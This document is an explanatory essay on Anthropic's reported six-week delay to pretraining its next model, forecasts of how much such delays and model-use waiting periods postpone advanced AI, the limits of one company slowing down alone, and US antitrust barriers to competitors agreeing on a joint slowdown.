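The same announcement, on November 30, 2026, included a more visible sacrifice. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, postponing pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the view that people can never cut the risks of AI "to precisely zero" but can make them very small by building it carefully.

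*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage on Anthropic's decision that training the next generation would require better alignment and security than it had at the time. The company held back because it fell short of its own standard, nine months after it dropped its formal commitment to pause. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

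The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Three days is about 7 percent of six weeks.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have, and use what they learn when the big training run starts. Amodei accepts that this work will make up for some of the delay, "but far from all" of it.

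Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate what such waits would do to the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland estimates their effect on two earlier milestones:

| Measure, if kept up throughout | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
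|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for the first two milestones) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, but they stay modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so if that model is wrong, both are probably wrong.

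Counting days also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop spies from stealing its next model, the delay could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Whether it does depends on what more than 100 reassigned people achieve by January, which no forecast of capabilities can show.

### When only one company slows down

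Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But such a close race also limits what the delay can achieve. Suppose the leading developer waits six weeks and its nearest competitor is four weeks behind. The competitor reaches the next level of capability four weeks after the leader would have, so the world gets only four extra weeks, and the leader is behind for the last two weeks of its wait. If the two companies had been level, the delay would have gained the world no time.

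Amodei answers that a careful company can lead others to adopt its practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety framework, but less plausible for a delay, since a competitor gains most by not copying it.

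The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But they had been trading for less than two weeks, and a new stock can jump for many reasons.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and eventually governments will have to cooperate, and quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

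### Why competitors can't simply agree

In the United States, a company can decide on its own to slow down without breaking antitrust law, but competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking it. The law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to release products later can look like one.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

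Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government settled a case against the big American carmakers, which it had accused of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers too had agreed to slow down a technology, and people breathed dirtier air as a result. A good motive isn't a reliable defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful.

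Altman is right about much of safety work. A company can hire more researchers, test its safeguards and delay its own training without asking anyone, and Anthropic delayed its training without a waiver. But the legal risk comes from seeking a promise from competitors to delay too, which would make the delay more useful. Even a failed lawsuit could make executives careful about discussing such a promise. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which conversations are safe, but it wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

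Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the same waiting period of every developer, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another. But an American law wouldn't bind developers in China. If they are six to 12 months behind, the United States could slow down by about that much before they caught up, whereas Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.
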